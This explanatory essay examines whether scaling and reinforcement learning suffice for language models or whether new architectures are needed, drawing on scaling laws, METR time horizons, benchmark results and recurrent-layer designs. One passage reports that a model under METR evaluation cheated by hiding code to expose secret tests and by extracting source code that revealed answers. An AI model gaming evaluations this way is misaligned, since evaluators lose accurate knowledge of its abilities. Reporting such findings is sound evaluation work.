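# Can new architectures, training objectives or multimodal data overcome the limits of large language models?

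## What a language model is and which limits are disputed

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Nearly all LLMs use a 2017 network design called the transformer, and developers have improved them since then largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. Their abilities are uneven. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has noted that they can solve complex mathematical problems but still struggle with "some very dumb problems" (R&D World, *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*). Some researchers expect such weaknesses to shrink with more computing power and training. Others attribute them to the network design, the goal of predicting text or the reliance on text as training data, and think that scale alone will not remove them.

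### From text to a probability

Given the input "The capital of France is", software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model stores a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token in its vocabulary. It adds a second vector, which encodes position, to the vector of each token in the input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of proven results about this model design, gives the sum as x_i = WE(w_i) + PE(i), where WE is the word embedding and PE is the positional encoding.

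The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions. Attention multiplies each position's vector by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of position i's query with position j's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key, gives a score for how relevant j is to i. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one (scores of 2 and 0 become about 0.88 and 0.12), and position i receives the weighted sum of the values. In a language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, because the later ones are what the model has to predict. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to the position's existing vector.

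After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. "Paris" might get 0.9. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the network again to get the next one.

Training compares the probabilities with real text. The training objective, or loss, is the average of −log p(next token) over all T tokens of the training text:

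loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given all earlier tokens)

Suppose that at three places in a text, the model gives the token that actually comes next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, 1.39, is the model's loss. A model that split its probability equally among four tokens at every place, one of them correct, would have the same loss. An algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly calculates which direction lowers the loss for each adjustable number in the network (its weights, or parameters) and moves the number slightly in that direction. The formula for the loss doesn't measure truth, so a false sentence that people often write gets a high probability, just as a true one does.

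Developers normally freeze a model's weights once training ends. The model can still use new information that a user puts in the input, which researchers call in-context learning, but this doesn't change the weights. Products that seem to remember a user generally store notes and paste them into later inputs.

### What the later stages add

Training on general text is called pretraining. It produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly and has absorbed a great deal of language, fact and style. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes afterwards, the model writes whole answers, a person or an automatic checker scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward depends on the finished answer instead of the next token, so the model can learn from its own attempts at a problem as well as from human-written text. Researchers disagree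 about whether RL adds abilities or only brings out ones the model gained in pretraining.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes out as tokens before it answers. It adds computation without changing the model's weights. A 100-layer network that answers immediately does 100 layers of sequential computation. If it first writes 1,000 tokens, it runs through all 100 layers again for each one, and each pass can use the tokens already written. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe transformers with this ability as strictly more powerful than transformers without it.

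### The scaling law

Bigger models with more training text reach a lower loss, and they do so regularly enough that researchers can fit a formula to it. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave it its usual form in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, a and b from many training runs of different sizes. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is not fully predictable. For example, nobody can be sure which word comes after "She was born in". A/N^a is the loss added because the model is finite, and B/D^b is the loss added because the data is finite.

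As an illustration with invented round numbers, let E = 1.7, A = B = 400 and a = b = 1/3. A model with 1 billion parameters and 8 billion training tokens then has a loss of 1.7 + 400/1,000 + 400/2,000, which is 2.3. Multiplying the parameters by eight lowers the loss to 2.1, and multiplying them by eight again lowers it to 2.0. The second increase adds eight times as many parameters as the first but reduces the loss by only half as much. If the data stay at 8 billion tokens, the loss can't fall below 1.9, however large the model is.

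The formula is a fit to past training runs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, stresses this in the R&D World article, where he compares scaling laws to Moore's Law, which is an empirical observation rather than a property of the universe. The formula also predicts only the loss, not how much a given drop in loss helps with a particular task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes the question of whether scaling will keep delivering gains from the question of whether those gains would ever be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at almost any intellectual task. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025), which could be true even if the scaling law held for decades.

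### The alleged limits

Seven complaints recur in the sceptical case.

- Fixed computation per token. The stack of layers has a set height, so an easy token and a hard one get the same number of sequential steps, unless the model writes out intermediate tokens.
- Weak state tracking, which means losing the record of something that changes step by step, such as which cup hides a ball after thirty swaps. A transformer has no running memory that it updates as it reads, and must work out the current state from the whole history.
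- Unreliability over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot repair its slips, completes a hundred dependent steps only about 37% of the time.
- Invented facts, or hallucinations: fluent statements that are false, including references to works that do not exist.
- Poor physical understanding. The systems have made great advances with speech and images and still lack a deeper grasp of physical reality, according to the researchers whose findings The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* summarises.
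- Heavy data needs. A person reads a tiny fraction of what an LLM trains on, and still learns to speak, reason and drive.
- No lasting learning after deployment, because the weights are frozen.

The driving comparison comes from *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer. Its reporter needed 50 supervised hours to prepare for a driving test, while Waymo's self-driving system has driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. But Waymo's system is not an LLM, so the example is evidence against current machine learning in general and gives no special reason to abandon language models.

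The list also mixes features of the models' design with observations about their behaviour. Nobody disputes that a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers or that developers freeze its weights, but people disagree about how much this matters. Invented facts and failures on long tasks are observed behaviours, which change from one generation of models to the next. The Transformer article acknowledges that frontier models are getting better at long multi-step work, though they often remain unreliable at it.

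### Three meanings of "fundamental"

People who call such a limit fundamental may mean that overcoming it is impossible in principle, that it is possible but impractical, or that current training methods leave something out. These claims are very different, but invented facts can illustrate all three. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make all three kinds of argument in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*.

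Their argument for impossibility in principle uses Cantor's diagonal technique. They list the models as h_0, h_1, h_2 and so on, and all possible inputs as s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on. They then define a function f, the "true answer", so that f(s_i) always differs from what model h_i outputs on s_i. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one input. A companion argument uses the halting problem. No program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop, so a model that must answer yes or no will be wrong on infinitely many cases.

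Both arguments are valid, but they hold for any network and any training method, as Mohsin and colleagues say, so they give no reason to prefer a rival to the transformer. The function f is constructed only to contradict the list, and nothing ties it to questions about medicine or case law. The diagonal construction also counts any output that differs from f as a hallucination, including "I don't know", which most people who worry about invented facts would welcome when a model doesn't know the answer.

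The argument about training data concerns facts that follow no pattern. Knowing a million people's birthdays does not help with the next person's. For m unrelated yes-or-no facts, Mohsin and colleagues say a model needs on the order of (m/ε²) × log(m/δ) training examples, where ε is the tolerated error rate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. The 1/ε² factor seems too steep if the examples are correct, since seeing each fact once is then enough. If a million facts were equally common, it would take a little over 14 million random draws on average to see them all. But real text does not present facts evenly, and a fact found in one obscure document may appear once in the training data or never. Learning such rare facts through training alone would still take a very large amount of data, whereas a model that can search a database may not need to learn them.

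In this example, the recipe gives the model no reason to admit ignorance. Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". On a question with four options, a blind guess therefore earns 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who train models to raise these scores reward bluffing. Deducting half a point for each wrong answer, which requires no new network, would lower the average for a blind guess to −0.125 and make "I don't know" the better answer.

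A recent exchange mixed these meanings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a talk that he would bet on another new architecture, "as big of a gain as transformers" were over LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as an admission that scaling will not lead to AGI. But part of the transformer's advantage over older networks was that it was easier to train in parallel and at large scale, and a gain of that sort makes progress cheaper. Altman could expect a better architecture and still believe that the present one would reach AGI, later and at greater expense. Marcus's reading requires the stronger claim that the present design cannot reach AGI, which Altman does not make in the words Marcus quotes.

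### What still counts as a language model

The claim "LLMs cannot do X" is also hard to test because the systems people call LLMs keep changing. Frontier systems already take images as well as text, and their developers train them by reinforcement learning. Some openly released models are hybrids, which replace part of the attention with layers that have a fixed-size memory. If a system of this kind one day tracks state without error, neither side will have to change its position, because defenders of language models will say that a language model did it and critics will say that it took more than a language model.

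The network, the training objective and the data can each change separately, so it helps to specify which one did. Replacing attention layers with recurrent ones, while training on the same text with the same loss, changes only the network. Cutting images into patches and feeding them to an ordinary transformer alongside the words changes the data. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems keeps the network but changes the objective, and partly the data too, since the model now trains on its own answers. LeCun's preferred alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of missing or future input instead of the input itself. Despite its name, JEPA is primarily a change of objective, and engineers can build one from transformer layers.

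Some sceptics in the Transformer article blame the structure of the network, while others blame the way developers train it. Evidence against one explanation does not refute the other.

If a "language model" is a network whose first and largest training stage is predicting text, the term includes hybrids that combine transformer layers with other kinds, as well as systems that later learned from images and rewards. It excludes systems that learned mostly from video or robot trials, even if they use only transformer layers. Other definitions are possible, so a forecast about LLMs means little unless its author specifies one.

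### What researchers expect

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI, a figure often cited in this debate (AAAI, 2025). *Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025) describes the panel that ran the survey, a group of 24 researchers who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 under Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were mainly from academia and 19% from corporate research; about a fifth were students, and just over half came from North America (AAAI, 2025). Fortune compared the result with LeCun's remark and concluded that most academics in the field appeared to back him.

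That goes further than the survey does. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world), so the 76% probably describes the people who chose the AGI theme, not all 475 respondents. The embodied AI chapter warns about this self-selection. The wording is a bigger problem, because "current AI approaches" is broader than LLMs and leaves each respondent to decide whether a hybrid network or heavier use of reinforcement learning would still be current. Someone who thinks language models need one modest fix could give the same answer as someone who thinks neural networks are a dead end.

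Other answers suggest that many respondents saw symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic, as a remedy. Of those who took the reasoning questions, 61.8% estimated that such techniques must make up at least half of a system that reasons at human level. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority of respondents did not expect neural networks alone to reach human-level intelligence. The replies are at least a year and a half old and predate much of the reinforcement learning now used to train frontier models.

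No one seems to have surveyed researchers on AAAI's question since. The nearest successor is a 12-person panel's report, published by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence on 10 November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that the approach is now running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. The group is small and overlaps with the earlier one. Its chair, Michael Wooldridge, also sat on the AAAI panel, and another member, Peter Norvig, contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI. Its judgement is also mainly about cost and supply. Language models already spend more time on hard problems by writing longer chains of thought,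 so the panel's forecast could come true without anyone replacing language models.

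## The case that scaling and reinforcement learning are enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that today's methods lack nothing essential. He set out this view in 2017 in a document titled "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he listed what matters: raw computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and numerical techniques that keep a huge training run stable. He thinks that further cleverness, including the idea that "we need a new method to do something", matters very little. He gives this approach a 90% chance of producing "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Amodei's company sells language models, so the track record of these methods deserves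 more weight than his confidence in them.

### The Bitter Lesson

Amodei says his hypothesis is basically the one that Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made famous. Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build a human understanding of the game into their programs. Search also prevailed in Go twenty years later, once programs combined it with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features.

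Sutton's explanation is that a researcher's compute hardly grows over the year or two of a research project, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to improve a system. Over a longer period, compute grows enormously, and hand-built knowledge tends to make a system worse at using the extra compute. If the argument applies to language models, a built-in physics engine or symbolic reasoner would help for a while, but a larger general model would later outperform the system that used it.

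The history supports general methods better than it supports the transformer. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which builds in the assumption that the same visual pattern can appear anywhere in an image. A new architecture that made better use of compute would fit his lesson, as the transformer did in 2017. Sutton also wanted systems that "can discover like we can", a goal that fits awkwardly with a model that learns mainly from what people have already written. Patel describes him as unconvinced by LLMs.

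### Prediction is still improving

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats next-token prediction as central to AI development. He describes that development as building a large computer, training a predictor on it, and then using prompting and reinforcement learning to draw out what the predictor can already do, though researchers dispute the last claim. He also published the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it kept out of training, a figure laboratories usually keep secret. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for the latest models. If these losses use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to an even choice among 2.7 tokens, and a loss of 0.8 is equivalent to an even choice among 2.2.

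In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the data as confirmation that pretraining is still worthwhile.

OpenAI's chart counts against the idea that training models on prediction had stopped yielding gains, but it doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because it shows loss by date, not by model size or amount of data. The company attributes the 2026 acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If some of that research changed the network's architecture, part of the gain supports the case for new architectures.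 The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Zvi doubts this but notes that the test sample is small.

Pachocki himself says that no one could predict which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year before a model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving them in quick succession.

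### A second way to spend compute

In OpenAI's chart, the loss also barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Zvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reinforcement learning, other training after the base model, and the shift to written reasoning. This supports the scaling case because it means developers had a second way to use compute when pretraining slowed.

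Amodei says that reinforcement learning follows the same kind of curve as pretraining. On mathematics contests and many other tasks, performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time. If ten times as much training raises a score from 50 to 60, reaching 70 takes another tenfold increase. Patel points out that nobody has published a general scaling law for reinforcement learning, so outsiders must rely on a few published curves and what the laboratories tell them.

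Written reasoning makes a large difference. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests on 43 benchmarks in which models had to answer without any intermediate steps. Under this restriction, models such as GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes, and this length has doubled about once a year since 2019. GPT-5, an older model, reached the same success rate on software tasks that take people 2 hours and 17 minutes when it could reason in writing and use tools. The tasks differ, so the exact ratio between these times means little. But the gap is what one would expect if a fixed stack of layers limits what a model can compute in a single pass and writing lets it get around much of that limit.

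Amodei answers the complaint that models need so much data by saying that training resembles evolution as much as it resembles a human childhood. People are born with brains that evolution has already organised, whereas a network starts from random numbers. He says trained models learn quickly from material in a long input. Patel asks why companies then build separate practice environments to teach a model each piece of office software. Amodei replies that the aim is a broad range of tasks. GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had taught it, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by what amounted to crude linear regression. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise similarly as the range of tasks widens.

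One weakness of the comparison with evolution is that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to store the contents of a training set. Evolution may instead have given humans a better way of learning, which is what the critics say language models lack. Amodei admits that the difference between how much data humans and models need is a puzzle, but guesses that it won't matter.

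### The record on harder tasks

The best-known measure of progress is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time the humans took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work, and the model itself usually finishes much faster.

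METR (2026) re-estimated its figures in January on a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of 320 minutes. (In March METR fixed an error that had inflated recent values by up to about a fifth.) An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours. The horizon therefore doubled at least four times in about thirteen months.

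Models improved even faster at mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems at the launch in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. Epoch had by then corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. The corrections can't explain the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unanswerable, a perfect solver would have scored 58%.

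Zvi reports in passing in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He says the proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof holds up, it would be stronger evidence than any benchmark score, but a remark in a newsletter is not enough to establish it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Epoch estimates that scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own version of the index has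 risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. These numbers rank the models, but they don't show that progress is constant. Lewis's *General capability* (2026) argues that no existing scale measures ability in equal units, as degrees measure temperature. Without such a scale, nobody can say exactly whether ability is growing exponentially or slowing down.

### How much the time horizons leave out

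METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the figure for Mythos Preview is roughly at the limit of what they can measure. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scores those runs.

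Many jobs also need better odds than 50%. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours for 80% success. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, a simple curve through both points gives

chance of success = 16 / (16 + task length in hours)

On this curve, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR can't measure a 99% horizon accurately, so the figure is only an illustration. But METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend to those at lower reliability, which supports the case for scaling. If the ten-minute horizon also doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in a little under two years. Unreliability would then delay automation but not permanently limit it.

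Naam's main objection is that the tasks are too tidy. From internal company data, he estimates that agents reach 80% success on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's chart gives tasks 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and an insider would be faster. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

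METR's most recent results, from 20 November 2026, add longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but judgement lags behind coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Amodei is very confident about tasks that a computer can check but slightly less so about others, such as writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR. He says that training on checkable tasks already carries over substantially to other tasks, but METR's results suggest that it has not yet carried over far enough.

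### Could a language model find the missing idea?

Even if human-level AI needs a new architecture or a new way of learning, as critics argue, language models could help find it. They are doing a growing share of AI research, so a missing idea would stop progress only if they were unable to help discover it. Pachocki expects them to start making such discoveries soon. He writes that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and that AI could set off a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027".

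OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures, and staff may have changed which tasks they handed over as the agents improved. iXBT reports that OpenAI's researchers credited the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mostly to people. Some pretraining specialists had worked out parts of the design with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that it had suggested important ideas.

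The closest thing to an outside check comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning.

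This estimate weakens an objection that looked strong two months earlier, when Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of research speed. METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released, and Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the change of pace is hard to see without them. The size of the effect is still uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate drops to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

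Faster research along familiar lines is also different from discovering a new architecture. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result. Two cases are very few, and newer models have come out since, but the results fit METR's finding about judgement. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly describes METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

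Architecture research suits language models in one respect, because a computer can score much of it. An agent can change a small network, train it and see whether the loss fell. One of the five tests METR (2026) used to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 was a budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. Agents that are poor at choosing research questions may therefore still be able to find a better way of predicting text. A method that lets models retain what they learn after deployment would be harder to find this way, because the loss on a fixed text doesn't measure that ability and someone would first have to devise a good test.

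If a language model did invent its own replacement, the critics would have been right about the architecture but wrong to think that money spent on language models did not help to find a better one.

### What rising scores say about a limit in principle

High scores have refuted the prediction that language models would never solve research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers, but they can't show that the approach has no ceiling. METR finds that an exponential curve fits its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, but it also notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential. Until the curve bends, the data provide almost no evidence about whether or where it would level off. It is similarly hard to tell from the loss how close a model is to a ceiling, because OpenAI doesn't know the lowest value that a model could reach, as The Vanguard USA's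 *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports.

Some alleged limits also concern problems of unlimited length. A network that could track a ball under shuffled cups for 10,000 swaps and no further would have a real limit, but it would still get full marks on any test with thirty swaps. Whether this limit matters depends on how often people need to track more than 10,000 swaps.

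Low scores are just as easy to misread, because they can rise quickly. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of difficult work in fields such as chip design, law and biology, on which the best model scored 12%. But scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 started even lower, at about 5%, and it stopped being a useful test after fourteen months.

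## The case for a different network

Jerry Tworek led OpenAI's work on o1 and o3, the models that introduced long written reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. He left in January 2026, after almost seven years, to start Core Automation. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company wants learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and architectures that scale better than the transformer. Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026), citing Wired, reports that Tworek had trouble getting resources for his next projects and fell out with Jakub Pachocki over the direction of research.

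### Why Tworek changed his mind

After GPT-3 and GPT-4, Tworek believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece of AGI, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with him and his co-founder, Rohan Anil. From inside the lab, he then saw each generation of models score higher and reason better, but the progress didn't fully carry over into reliable work outside it.

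Tworek attributes this to how laboratories choose their tasks. Researchers pick an ability, build training tasks for it and then measure it with similar tasks, so the scores are bound to rise. They can even run short of problems hard enough to train on while users still bring vague requests and combinations of tasks that nobody prepared for. When the model fails at one of these, people collect the failures, add data and train it again, which leads Tworek to conclude that the laboratory is doing the learning.

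In a January 2026 podcast, Tworek allowed that RL may still be young and that broader ability may emerge with more of it. But he leaned towards the view that something new is necessary, according to Stellar Moments' summary of the episode, *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026). He said that models that fail become "hopeless pretty quickly" because they cannot update what they know in response. He also said that there are "basically no limits" to how far training can improve a model on its own objective. His criticisms concern cost and everything outside that objective. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, he is aiming for models that learn continuously and need 100 times less data.

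Tworek knows these systems better than almost any outside critic, but he has not published experiments that would let others check his diagnosis, and Core Automation was already seeking between $500 million and $1 billion when he gave it. His forecast for 2025 was also wrong. METR's finding that judgement lags behind coding fits both Tworek's view and Amodei's expectation that RL will generalise as it is applied to a wider range of tasks. The word "hopeless" now seems too strong, because Claude Mythos Preview later completed half of a set of tasks that take people 16 hours, and it could hardly have done so without recovering from some of its mistakes.

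Whether the network is to blame here is also debatable. Developers can keep training a transformer after release, though they risk damaging what it already knows. Tworek blames the architecture because he wants the network itself to contain a mechanism that decides which experiences to keep and how to fit them in with old knowledge, which a transformer lacks.

### A patch for too little depth

Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models, complains more specifically that a transformer has only a few dozen to about a hundred layers to work out each token. 机器之心 reports that he regards chain of thought as a patch for the architecture. In his account, pretraining supplies too little depth, RL teaches the model to gain more by writing, and engineers then look for ways to make the writing faster. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large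 one checks them together, but harder questions still need longer and more expensive answers.

Zuzanna Stamirowska, chief executive of the start-up Pathway, makes much the same criticism. She told Lorica in *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026) that with chain of thought "we're essentially gluing it on top of a transformer", a design she considers badly suited to handling time and learning from experience. Pathway has built a 150-million-parameter model, BDH, that reasons in its internal numbers instead.

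Writing a token also discards information. Suppose a model represents each position with 4,096 16-bit numbers, or 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. Later passes can use earlier positions through attention, but each layer has access only to those positions' representations at that same layer. The last layer's result can therefore return to the first layer only as a written token.

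Written reasoning is still a useful patch. It accounts for much of what language models have gained since 2024, and a written "7" stays a 7, while an internal vector can drift a little with each step. Anil's argument shows that adding depth to a transformer takes a lot of computing resources, so a more efficient source of depth would be valuable. But he thinks an architecture that is better in theory has no practical value if it runs badly on real hardware, and Core Automation doesn't insist on abandoning the transformer altogether.

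### Linear recurrent layers

Attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A recurrent layer keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at each token. LSTMs did this decades ago and could track a changing state, but every update passed through a non-linear function, so the computer had to process tokens one at a time during training. A linear recurrent layer leaves that function out. Two successive linear updates can be combined into one, so a chip can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, keep merging the results the same way, and process 1,024 tokens in about ten rounds.

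One widely used layer of this kind is Gated DeltaNet. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, built a 7-billion-parameter language model around this version:

S_t = S_(t-1) a_t (I - 2 b_t k_t k_t^T) + v_t k_t^T

y_t = S_t q_t

S_t is the memory after token t, a table of numbers that starts at zero. From each token the layer computes an address k_t (a vector of length one), some content v_t, a query q_t, and two numbers between 0 and 1, a_t and b_t. I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The layer first multiplies the whole memory by a_t, so old contents fade. The expression in brackets then multiplies what is stored at the address k_t by 1 - 2b_t and leaves the rest unchanged. If b_t is close to 0, the contents at that address hardly change; if it is 1/2, they disappear; if it is close to 1, they change sign. The layer then adds v_t at that address.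 Finally, it reads the memory at the address q_t to produce its output y_t.

The change of sign makes state tracking possible. Suppose the memory is a single number, which an initial token has set to 1, and the layer must track whether it has read an odd or even number of ones. It multiplies the memory by -1 when it reads a 1 and by +1 when it reads a 0. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the memory becomes -1, -1, +1 and -1, and the final minus sign means "odd".

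A layer can't do this if its multipliers can't be negative. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that a long run of ones makes such a layer's memory either grow without limit or approach a fixed value, and eventually the computer can't distinguish an odd count from an even one. The multiplier must also vary with the token, because otherwise the layer would flip on the zeros too. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) notes that many earlier layers met only one of these two requirements. Mamba adjusts its multipliers to the token but keeps them from going below zero, while S4D allows negative multipliers but uses the same ones for every token.

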